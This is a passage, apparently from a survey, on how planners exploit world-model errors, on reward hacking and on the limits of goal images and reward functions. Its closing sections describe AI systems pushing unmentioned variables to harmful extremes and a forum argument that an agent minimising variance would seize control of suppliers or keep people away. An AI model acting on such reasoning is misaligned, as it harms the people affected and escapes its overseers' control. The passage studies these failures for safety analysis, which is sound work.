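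An underestimate of the same size does much less harm. If the gap worked 95% of the time and the model predicted 20%, the robot would take the corridor, and its chance of success would be only 5 percentage points lower.

The model's error about the gap would barely affect its average accuracy. If the model were exactly right about 999 other routes, its average error over all 1,000 would be 0.075 percentage points. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) also points out that a model can match the recorded futures closely but rank untried actions in the wrong order.

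### The best of 300 plans

A planner can exploit a model's errors even if the model isn't badly wrong in any one place. Suppose a planner compares 300 equally good plans, and the model's score for each has an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The score of any plan picked in advance is right on average. But the largest of the 300 errors averages about $2.9\sigma$, and the plan with that error gets the highest score. With 8 plans the average would be $1.4\sigma$, and with 900 it would be $3.2\sigma$.

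Because these plans are equally good, the planner loses nothing by its choice except an accurate forecast. The errors start to cost something when the plans differ. If their true quality also follows a Gaussian distribution, with standard deviation $\tau$, then the share of a plan's apparent advantage that is real averages

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Early in a search, the plans vary widely. If $\tau$ is twice $\sigma$, 80% of an apparent advantage is real. As the search narrows, the plans become more alike. If $\tau$ shrinks to $\sigma$ while the errors stay the same size, only 50% is real, and the planner's choice depends as much on the errors as on real differences between the plans.

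Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran candidate plans in a simulator to measure how much of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carries over to their true costs. They used DINO-WM, the world model with a fixed image encoder, on a task called Wall, in which a dot has to go through a door into another room. The share that carried over was 85% after 10 rounds of the cross-entropy method and 44% after 20 rounds.

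### When a longer search finds a worse plan

In the same experiments, success on Wall peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Wherever Tian and colleagues could compare a failed final plan with an earlier successful one, the model predicted a lower cost for the failed plan.

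Much of the trouble came from the training data. In the recorded images the dot moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in position for each action. Its error on held-out data still looked normal. The search then favoured actions that were too large.

In seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of previously solved problems, compared with at most 8% in the other six. Wall was among the worst cases. More search helps at first, because a short search may not find any plan that works. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) raised the success rate of single plans on Push-T, the block-pushing task, from 12.5% to 67.4% by increasing the search from 320 candidate plans to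 9,000. After the larger search, however, the best-scoring plan did no better than one picked at random from the last round.

In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) documented one wrong choice of plan in detail. After LeWorldModel failed to move a cube to its goal, they reset the simulator to the starting state and ran another plan that the search had considered but rejected.

| | Plan the agent followed | Alternative plan |
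|---|---|---|
| Predicted planning cost | 2.87 | 55.00 |
| Cost computed from the image actually reached | 227.16 | 81.32 |
| Result | Failed within 50 steps | Succeeded at step 22 |

The encoder ranked the two real outcomes correctly, so the mistake came from the prediction, not the distance measure. The comparison is slightly artificial, because the cross-entropy method returns an average of its best candidates and might not have returned this alternative even with correct predictions.

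The images given to a planner can also mislead it. In another failed episode, Zeng and colleagues had altered only the appearance of the current and goal images, and the agent succeeded once they restored the originals for its first plan. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that altering a goal image too slightly for a person to notice can redirect a planner.

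### A reversal of preference

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a formal definition. Let $T$ be the real environment's transition probabilities and $\hat T$ the world model's, and let $J$ be the expected discounted return of a policy. The two are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

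The storeroom is an example if the return is the chance of arriving. In reality that chance is 0.90 through the corridor and 0.20 through the gap, but in the model it is 0.90 through the corridor and 0.95 through the gap. The definition concerns only the order of the policies, so a model can be wrong about every number and still be safe if it ranks the policies correctly.

The definition copies the one for reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which keeps the environment fixed and compares the reward function the designer wants with the one the designer wrote down. The pair is hackable if the two functions rank some two policies in opposite orders. Any case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking in the real environment by choosing a suitable second reward function, but not all reward hacking can be restated as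 model exploitation. For instance, if reward depends only on which action the agent takes, two reward functions can disagree about the best action, but no error about what happens next can change the ranking of policies.

The two failures leave different evidence. The arm that flipped the Lego brick collected its reward, and nothing it experienced later contradicted the score. When a robot gets stuck in the gap, however, its camera image doesn't match its prediction.

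### Why exploitation is almost unavoidable

The main theorem covers any policy set that contains an open set, meaning it includes some policy and every small adjustment to that policy's action probabilities. On such a set, every world model whose ranking of the policies differs from the true one is exploitable, unless the policies are all equally good in reality or all equally good in the model.

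Two rankings can differ without reversing any pair, because one may tie policies that the other separates. The theorem rules that out. The proof compares the gradients of the real and predicted returns, which describe how each return changes with the policy. If the two gradients don't point in the same direction at some policy, there is a small change to that policy that raises the real return and lowers the predicted one. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the real and predicted returns rank in opposite orders. If the gradients point the same way wherever neither is zero, the two rankings must agree everywhere.

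Skalse and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for reward functions, but their proof doesn't carry over to transition probabilities. A policy's return is linear in the rewards but non-linear in the transition probabilities, which, unlike rewards, can't be negative and must add up to 1. The new proof covers both cases. It also applies when the set contains only policies close to the best, or only nearly deterministic policies, so an agent cannot avoid the problem by considering only good policies.

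The theorem doesn't cover a planner that compares 300 plans, because the planner is choosing from a finite list. Finite lists help somewhat with reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, for any reward function there is another that ranks a finite list of policies differently without reversing any pair. World models have no such guarantee. In a counterexample with two states, two actions and three policies, one policy earns a reward at every step wherever it goes, another never earns any, and the third always has a return in between. Every possible world model ranks the three in the same order, so no model can give a different but safe ranking. This example rules out only the general guarantee, since no policy in it exploits a model's errors. It is not known which finite lists are safe, but the corridor and the gap form an unsafe list of two.

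### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Small reversals may not matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a weaker property. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if reality prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any set of next states. Then no such reversal can occur if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

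$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ this simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model whose error never exceeds 1% has a safe horizon of 11 steps, and one whose error never exceeds 0.01% has a safe horizon of 101. The model therefore has to become 100 times more accurate for the agent to look about ten times as far ahead. At a discount factor of 0.98, the effective horizon is 50 steps and the largest permitted error is about 0.04%.

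Because the definition requires both differences to exceed $\varepsilon$, it can miss a large real loss. In the storeroom, the predicted return is only 0.05 higher for the gap, so the pair counts as a small reversal even though the robot loses 0.70. The proof limits such losses within the safe horizon, where the real and predicted returns of any single policy differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Choosing between two policies by their predicted returns can therefore lose at most $2\varepsilon$ of real return.

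These results assume finite numbers of states and actions and an agent that can see the full state. A robot arm with a camera meets neither condition, and the paper leaves such cases to future work. The formula also depends on the model's largest error anywhere. If crossing the gap were a single step, the error of 75 percentage points there would cut the safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ to about two steps, even for tasks that never involve the gap. Computing $\delta$ requires knowing the true probabilities. The inevitability theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or lose much by it.

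Stating the task as a goal doesn't avoid these problems, because a goal amounts to a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. The paper uses a reward of this form in its own illustrations. Even if the user's photograph shows exactly the right result, the agent can choose a policy that reaches it only in the model. An agent that accepts any goal also needs a model that ranks policies correctly for every goal. The mistaken gap, for example, does no harm until a user sets a goal on the other side of it.

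### Planning less far and checking more often

Short plans stay within the safe horizon, but they may end long before a distant goal. Even perfect predictions then don't help much if the distance measure misjudges progress. For distant goals, Alrasheed and colleagues found that replanning raised the success rate of short plans only from 23% to 30%, while plans long enough to reach the goal did better despite their extra prediction error.

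Replanning limits how long the agent acts on a wrong prediction. Zhang and Li tested it on PointMaze, where the agent pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. The success rate rose from 77.1% with a single plan to 91.0% with replanning. On Push-T, the success rate rose only from 67.4% to 68.1%.

In a further test that helps explain the difference, the researchers re-ranked the planner's final candidates using images of where each one really ended, which removed prediction error from the ranking. This eliminated about nine-tenths of the loss from choosing badly on PointMaze but less than a tenth on Push-T, so the main fault on Push-T was in the distance measure. Replanning also uses computing time that could go into a better first plan. With the same total amount of search, a single large search on Push-T solved 70 of 144 episodes, while replanning solved 52. Nor can replanning recover the block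 if a plan based on a wrong prediction has already pushed it off the table.

### Penalising doubtful plans

An exploring agent seeks out states where an ensemble's predictions disagree, and a cautious planner can use this disagreement to avoid them. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes two established methods. PETS plans with an ensemble of networks, whose disagreement indicates that the model is extrapolating, and MOReL ends an imagined sequence when it goes beyond the recorded data.

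Suppose five networks predict success rates of 100%, 100%, 95%, 90% and 90% for the gap, and all five predict 90% for the corridor. The gap has the higher average, 95%, but its predictions have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the planner subtracts twice the standard deviation, the gap scores 85% and the corridor still scores 90%, so the planner chooses the corridor. If all five networks had predicted 95% for the gap, the penalty would be zero and the robot would head for the gap.

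Networks trained on the same faulty data can easily make the same error. That may be why an ensemble helped only partly when Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on Wall. The table gives the success of a single plan, without replanning.

| Method | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% |
| Actions limited to the recorded range | 52% | 61% |
| Search stopped at its best round | 56% | 68% |
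| Penalty for disagreement among five predictors | 61% | not tested |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% |
| Model retrained on corrected data | 82–85% | not tested |

The round-trip check is their own method. The world model predicts one latent state for every five actions. A small network estimates the sum of those five actions from two consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalises a plan whose actions don't add up to that estimate. The network estimates the sum rather than each action because many different sequences of five actions lead from one state to the same next state.

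The network learns from recorded transitions rather than predicted ones. This matters because a model's predictions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong about the world. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found models for which a decoding rule easily recovered the action from predicted transitions but failed on real ones.

The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. For planners that seldom solved a problem in one round of search and then failed it in a later one, the check did not significantly improve success and sometimes reduced it. With JEPA-WM, a model similar to DINO-WM, success on Push-T fell from 67% to 52%. Users therefore need to test whether a planner needs the check before adding it, by carrying out the planner's plan after every round of search on a set of test problems.

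### Staying near the recorded data

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the usual planning objective depends only on the predicted end state, so it doesn't keep the actions or the predicted states close to the training data. The simplest remedy is to limit each action to the range found in that data. This raised success on Wall but lowered it slightly on Cube, where only 3% of the planned actions were already out of range. The bad plans on Cube combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model mispredicted.

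Another approach is to have a learned policy propose a few sensible actions and use the world model only to choose among them. Alrasheed and colleagues did this with a robot policy that takes images and instructions as input. Using the world model to pick one of eight proposed actions raised success from 65% to 77% over 16 tasks. If the model's errors are independent, luck inflates the best score among eight options much less than the best among 300. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports that a fixed predictor could be used to separate good proposals from bad ones even where its rankings of plans found by gradient search were uninformative.

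Confining the planner to recorded routes is cautious, but it makes the agent less flexible. PLDM's planner sometimes steered a dot through a door that the dot had not used in any recording, which a planner with this restriction could not have done.

### Repairing the model

Practice in the real environment can remove the model's errors, while the other defences work around them. An agent that tries the gap and gets stuck records what happens there. LEXA's achiever makes real attempts for this reason. On Wall, retraining on corrected positions helped more than any change to the planner, although its advantage over the round-trip check was small enough to be due to chance.

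Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) point out in *RENEW* that real data can be expensive or dangerous to collect. Near-crashes in driving are one example. They propose showing people two imagined sequences and asking which is more physically realistic. If people were instead asked which sequence does the task better, they might choose one that reaches the goal by passing through a wall, which would reinforce the error.

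Their method directs the comparisons to situations where an ensemble disagrees most. In small simulated mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 83.8% to 96.5% in the smallest maze and from 87.9% to 94.9% in the largest. A program with access to the true dynamics made the comparisons in these tests, so the results don't show how well people would do. Comparisons also carry little information. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million of them to learn simple environments from scratch as well as a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

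## Which objectives can be stated as a state to reach, and which cannot?

Even a perfect world model only helps with objectives that the user can state. With a goal image, the user can state only one narrow kind of objective, reaching a particular state $g$. The corresponding reward function $r_g$ is 1 in $g$ and 0 in every other state. A world with ten states has ten reward functions of this kind, but 1,024 that give each state either 0 or 1, and infinitely many if other numbers are allowed.

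Some of those 1,024 are still goals in the everyday sense. "The red block is somewhere in the tray" assigns the value 1 to many states, since the block can lie in any corner and the arm can be anywhere. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that classical planning usually states a goal as a condition that is true of some states and false of others. A photograph shows only one of the states that meet the condition.

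### What an end state leaves out

Suppose the user wants the arm to put the red block in the tray without touching the blue one. If the arm knocks the blue block over and then stands it up again, the final image is the same as if the arm had never touched it. A planner that scores only the last predicted state, as LeWorldModel's does, gives both plans the same score.

A photograph of the goal also leaves out the order of events. A technician who wants the power switched off before the robot opens a cabinet can photograph the cabinet open and the switch off, but the photograph would look the same if the robot had opened the cabinet first.

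Keeping a condition true can only partly be stated as a state to reach. If the agent earns $r_g$ at every step, it has an incentive to stay in $g$ once it arrives. But staying in $g$ also requires everything else to stay the same, so the user can't ask the arm to keep the red block in the tray while it clears the rest of the table.

Objectives that involve quantities are even harder to express as a state to reach. If the goal is a picture of ten sorted blocks, the agent gets no credit for sorting nine and has no reason to sort an eleventh. The objective "sort as many blocks as possible in an hour" can't be given as a picture because it doesn't specify a final state.

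A goal also does not rank failures. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. An agent that walks into the fire and an agent that never leaves the start both earn 0 from the goal reward. Adding a reward of −1 for the fire makes walking into it score lower than staying at the start, and the size of that penalty determines how long a detour is worth taking to avoid the fire.

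A designer can express some of these objectives as states to reach by adding variables to the state. If the state includes a marker for whether the power was off when the cabinet opened, then "cabinet open, marker set" is a state to reach. A counter or a clock can be added in the same way. The marker doesn't appear in a camera image, though, so the user has to specify it some other way. One established way is a reward machine, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes as a finite-state automaton that assigns rewards according to what has happened so far. For the cabinet, it would need one state for "power still on" and another for "power off", and would reward opening the door only in the second.

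### Soonest or surest?

A goal can be ambiguous even when the user cares only about reaching it. Suppose one route gets the block to the tray in 2 steps with probability 0.6, and another does so in 10 steps with probability 0.95. If either fails, the block falls off the table and the agent can't try again. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of $\gamma$, a route that takes $T$ steps and succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected return of $p\gamma^T$.

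| Discount factor | Quick route | Sure route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.486 | 0.331 |
| 0.99 | 0.588 | 0.859 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the eight extra steps cut the value of arriving by more than half, so the agent takes the quick route and loses the block 40% of the time. At 0.99, they reduce that value by only about 8%, so the agent takes the slower, more reliable route. The agent switches routes at about 0.944.

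The goal image is the same in both rows. Whoever builds the agent chooses the discount factor, usually before any user has given the agent a goal image, and may think of it as a setting that keeps training stable. Replacing the discounted return with temporal distance doesn't settle which route is better either. The quick route is better if distance means the fewest steps in which the agent could arrive, but the expected number of steps is infinite for both routes because the agent may never arrive on either.

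The better route also depends on what happens after a failure. If a failed attempt put the block back at the start, the quick route would be better at both discount factors, because the agent could keep trying. A picture of the block in the tray doesn't show what happens when the arm drops it.

### A task that no reward expresses

Reward functions can express most of what a single goal state leaves out, but they also have limits. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Abel and colleagues tested this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest step.

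"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) considers three ways of describing a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, it proves that some tasks have no matching Markov reward. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

An even smaller task, adapted from their two-state example, shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its choice of button doesn't affect where it goes next. The user wants it to press different colours in the two rooms, so only red–blue and blue–red are acceptable.

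The buttons don't affect where the agent goes, so each policy's return is a sum of one part earned in the first room and one part earned in the second. Write $V_{RB}$ for the return from pressing red in the first room and blue in the second. Whatever the rewards are,

$$V_{RB} + V_{BR} = V_{RR} + V_{BB},$$

because both sides contain the same four parts. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger. No Markov reward can therefore separate them.

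A designer can still get acceptable behaviour. A reward of 1 for pressing red in the first room and 1 for pressing blue in the second makes red–blue the best policy, and the agent will learn it. But this reward specifies only that policy, not the rule that makes it acceptable. If the red button in the first room breaks, the agent has to press blue there. It still gets 1 for pressing blue in the second room, so it settles on blue–blue, which the user had ruled out.

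Adding memory solves the problem. If the state includes the last button pressed, the designer can reward the agent for pressing a different one.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a Markov reward can make a set of policies exactly the optimal ones only if the set includes every policy that mixes their actions. So no Markov reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if all three moves are optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

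Such tasks also occur outside puzzles. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, using environments with a few states and actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a small, fully known environment or reports that none exists.

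### The conditions behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a user's preferences must be like for a Markov reward to capture them. They start from preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and require five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

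- Completeness: the user can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if one option lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it.

The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. Adding the same first step to two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if the value $u$ of a history has the form

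$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ put in front of it. This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step.

The two-button task violates the fifth condition because the user prefers blue in the second room after red in the first, and red after blue. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or erase a preference, but it can't reverse one.

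A limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can while breaking at most one parcel a day on average. Each day, plan A makes 5 deliveries and breaks nothing, while plan B makes 10 and breaks two parcels. Plan B exceeds the limit, so the user prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot works that day. Plan A then averages 2.5 deliveries and no breakages a day, while plan B averages 5 deliveries and one breakage. Both plans are now within the limit, so the user prefers B.

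Attitudes to risk can also make an objective depend on earlier outcomes. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses 0 or 1 itself. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, for an average of 1.5. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. A user who dislikes variation enough will prefer the second policy, but the agent has to remember the first number to follow it. Bowling and colleagues point out that a Markov reward is again possible if the state includes the earlier outcome.

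People are most likely to resist the completeness condition. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A single reward must specify how much of one is worth giving up for another. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up any goal whose values can't be compared.

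Every goal of the form $r_g$ is a Markov reward, so goals have all of these limits. More expressive languages exist. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including reward machines and temporal logic, whose formulas can require that something always hold or that one thing happen before another. It finds none that is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods.

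### Turning a goal into something to avoid

An agent that learns without a task reward can pursue objectives other than reaching a goal state, because a planner can score the world model's predictions with any cost function the user can compute. For example, the planner PLDM could escape a pursuer after Sobal and colleagues reversed its cost function to maximise the distance to a given state. At each step, they gave the planner the pursuer's current state in place of a goal. The pursuer always took the shortest path to the agent, and the agent passed if it stayed at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps.

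The reversed cost is no longer a goal, since "away from the pursuer" isn't a state to reach. It is also stricter than the test, because the planner keeps trying to move the dot further away even when it is already safe. Most tasks combine something to reach with something to avoid. For example, the arm should reach the tray and keep clear of the blue block. A planner could minimise the distance to the tray minus $\lambda$ times the distance to the block, but someone has to choose $\lambda$. If it is too small, the arm may brush past the block, and if it is too large, the arm may never approach the tray. Choosing $\lambda$ is reward engineering again, although the designer can now try a new value without retraining the agent.

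### Learning first, choosing the reward later

A planner has to search again for every task. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, do most of that work in advance, using what they call forward-backward representations. The idea rests on the successor measure, which counts how often a policy will visit each state, with later visits counting for less:

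$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s') = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a,\, \pi).$$

Suppose only the red block's position matters, and we compare two policies at a discount factor of 0.9. The discounted visits add up to 10 for any policy.

| Policy | Tray | Table | Floor | Return if tray = 1 | Return if tray = 1, floor = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Careful | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

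The hasty policy is better for the plain goal, and the careful one is better once dropping the block has a price. Switching between the two rewards took only multiplication and addition, because the expected return is

$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\, r(s').$$

The visits depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so an agent can learn them before anyone sets it a task. But there are far too many policies to keep a separate table for each.

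Touati and Ollivier give each policy a label $z$, a list of $d$ numbers, and train two networks whose product approximates the successor measure:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\, \rho(s').$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs in the training data. The forward network $F$ summarises where a policy leads, and the backward network $B$ summarises how a state can be reached. Putting this into the formula for the return gives

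$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\big[r(s')\,B(s')\big].$$

The $d$ numbers in $z_r$ now represent the whole reward function. The policy $\pi_z$ is defined as the one that always picks the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$. When $z = z_r$, that quantity is the policy's own expected return, so the policy takes the best action according to its own values in every state, which makes it optimal. To get this policy, the agent only has to average $r(s')B(s')$ over recorded states, with no planning or further training.

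A single goal is the simplest case, $z = B(g)$. To reach $g$ while staying out of forbidden states $f_1, \dots, f_k$, the user can set

$$z = B(g) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} B(f_i),$$

which again needs a weight. The sum $B(g_1) + B(g_2)$ sends the agent to whichever of two goals is nearer. Touati and Ollivier point out that an agent trained only to reach goals can't take on either task afterwards.

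Their method reached plain goals in mazes, the video game Ms. Pacman and a simulated arm about as well as agents trained to reach goals, provided $d$ was large enough. They reported example trajectories rather than success rates for the more complex tasks.

### How much does "any reward" cover?

The guarantee of an optimal policy for every reward assumes perfect training and a large enough $d$. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that $d$ must be at least the number of state–action pairs. A maze with 100 squares and four moves needs a $d$ of at least 400, and a robot arm with continuous movements would need an infinite $d$. If $d$ is smaller, the predicted returns for some rewards will be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

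A small $d$ blurs the reward. Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped right next to its goal in a maze when $d$ was 25. Any part of a reward that is uncorrelated with $B$ drops out of $z_r$, so it has no effect on the agent's behavior.

Zheng and colleagues also found training unstable, because the representations and the policies depend on each other. Their simpler version learns which states one fixed policy visits, then improves on that policy once for each reward. Although it no longer aims for the optimal policy, it performed 24% better on average across ten simulated domains.

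Even perfect training would not remove the limits of Markov rewards. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, give an example with one state and two actions, in which the objective is to use both actions equally often. As with rock, paper and scissors, no reward makes that the only optimal policy, and the standard method may learn only policies that always choose the same action. Their version favours some randomness during training so that it can learn mixed policies too. At the time of use, it searches over $z$ for the policy that best meets the objective.

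### Goals, rewards and motions as prompts

Researchers call large agents of this kind behavioural foundation models. The user prompts them with a task, much as one prompts a language model. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, built one called Meta Motivo for a simulated human body with 69 control signals. It accepts three kinds of prompt, and turns each of them into a $z$:

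| Prompt | How the model computes $z$ |
|---|---|
| A pose to reach | $B(g)$ |
| A reward function | The average of $r(s)B(s)$ over sampled states |
| A motion to imitate | The average of $B(s)$ over the states in the motion |

Forward-backward training alone gives little guidance about which movements are worth learning, so Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained the policies to move like the people in about 29 hours of recordings. The recordings contained only body positions, without actions or rewards.

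The largest version reached 66% of 50 chosen poses and followed 84% of motions it had not seen in training. On 45 reward functions, it earned on average 72% as much reward as an agent trained separately for each one. It did poorly on movements far from the recordings, such as those on the ground.

Later models have brought the method to real humanoid robots, but what a user can ask for still depends on what $B$ receives as input. Meta Motivo's inputs describe only its own body. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that the same is true of the backward network in BFM-Zero, a controller for the G1 humanoid robot. A reward that depends on a cube, a door or a contact force therefore isn't a function of that network's input.

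Some of these gaps are closing. Yan and colleagues note that BFM-Zero's goals also leave out where the robot stands and which way it faces, and their own system, BeJEPA, adds both. *P-BFM* (2026) gives the policy a view of the terrain, so the robot can adapt its steps while the reward specifies the task. If a controller senses only the robot's body, a user can ask for an outstretched arm but not for the red block to be in the tray, whether the prompt is a goal, a reward or a motion.

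## What does a goal picture or an instruction leave unsaid?

A goal image can contain irrelevant details and omit things the user cares about. A user who photographs the red block in the tray cares only that the block is there, but the photograph also records the lighting and the positions of the arm and the blue block. An agent that compares whole images or whole latent states tries to reproduce all of these. The photograph also gives the agent no information about a cup just outside the frame.

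### What the photograph covers

| Variable | Relation to the photograph | For the user |
|---|---|---|
| Red block inside the tray | Visible | Wanted |
| The block's exact spot and angle in the tray | Visible | Incidental |
| The arm's parked position | Visible | Incidental |
| Light and shadows | Visible | Incidental |
| Where the blue block stands | Visible | Incidental |
| A cup next to the tray | Out of frame | Unmentioned |
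| A crack in the underside of the red block | Hidden | Unmentioned |
| Whether the block stays in the tray overnight | Later | Unmentioned |
| Strain on the gripper's motor | On the way | Unmentioned |

Incidental details in a goal photograph can change what the agent does. If somebody moves the blue block to the other end of the table after the user takes the photograph, the agent may carry it back, even though the user doesn't mind where it is. If the sun has since gone behind a cloud, no action can restore the shadows, so the planning cost may never reach zero. The arm's position often does the most harm, because latent distance can depend far more on the arm than on the object.

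Variables left out of the goal cause the opposite problem, because a plan that knocks the cup onto the floor can score as well as one that doesn't.

Reward functions have gaps of this kind too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares them to contracts, which rarely cover every eventuality because writing a complete one would be impossible or too expensive. People who expect to learn more later may deliberately sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it. The paper recommends that AI researchers design for a gap between the stated objective and the real one, since they can't close it.

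### When do unmentioned variables go to extremes?

Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a formal version of this warning in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world $s$ is a list of $L$ attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the state must satisfy $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute. A robot is given an objective that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them.

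If the robot finishes optimising and settles in a state, every unmentioned attribute must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them, use the freed resources on a mentioned attribute, and score higher.

That is harmless if the lowest value is tolerable. A second theorem covers the case where it isn't. It assumes, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. If an unmentioned attribute can also fall far enough, optimising the partial objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level.

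Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. In the table, the starting values are illustrative, the minimum is zero, and the system's objective includes only revenue and quality.

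| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the system starts with too little revenue and quality, but later it does harm. Someone who tested the system only up to the midpoint would conclude that the objective was good.

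The theorem assumes that the attributes compete for a shared resource, that the objective always rewards more of the attributes it includes, and that optimisation continues without limit. The goal "the red block is in the tray" doesn't satisfy the last two assumptions. Once the block is there, the agent can't raise its score by sacrificing something else, which is the exchange the proof relies on. If the task ends when the block arrives, the agent can only do damage on the way, though it could still hit the cup if the cup is on the quickest path to the tray.

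A modest target is less safe when the outcome is uncertain. The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* imagines an AI system that should make exactly 15 widgets and pays a cost of $(v-15)^2$ for making $v$. The expected cost has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-15)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[v]-15\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v).$$

An ordinary factory that averages 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2 has an expected squared error of 4 against a target of 15. If the system running the factory builds spare capacity and takes control of its suppliers, it might cut the standard deviation to 0.5 and the expected squared error to 0.25. The post argues that a sufficiently powerful system would therefore have a reason to seize control even with an unremarkable target.

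A planning cost based on squared latent distance has the same form. LeWorldModel predicts a single outcome for each plan, so its planner ignores the variance, but a planner that averaged the cost over several possible outcomes would account for it. How much this matters also depends on when the task ends. If the agent is scored on whether the block is still in the tray tomorrow, keeping people away from the table would improve its score.

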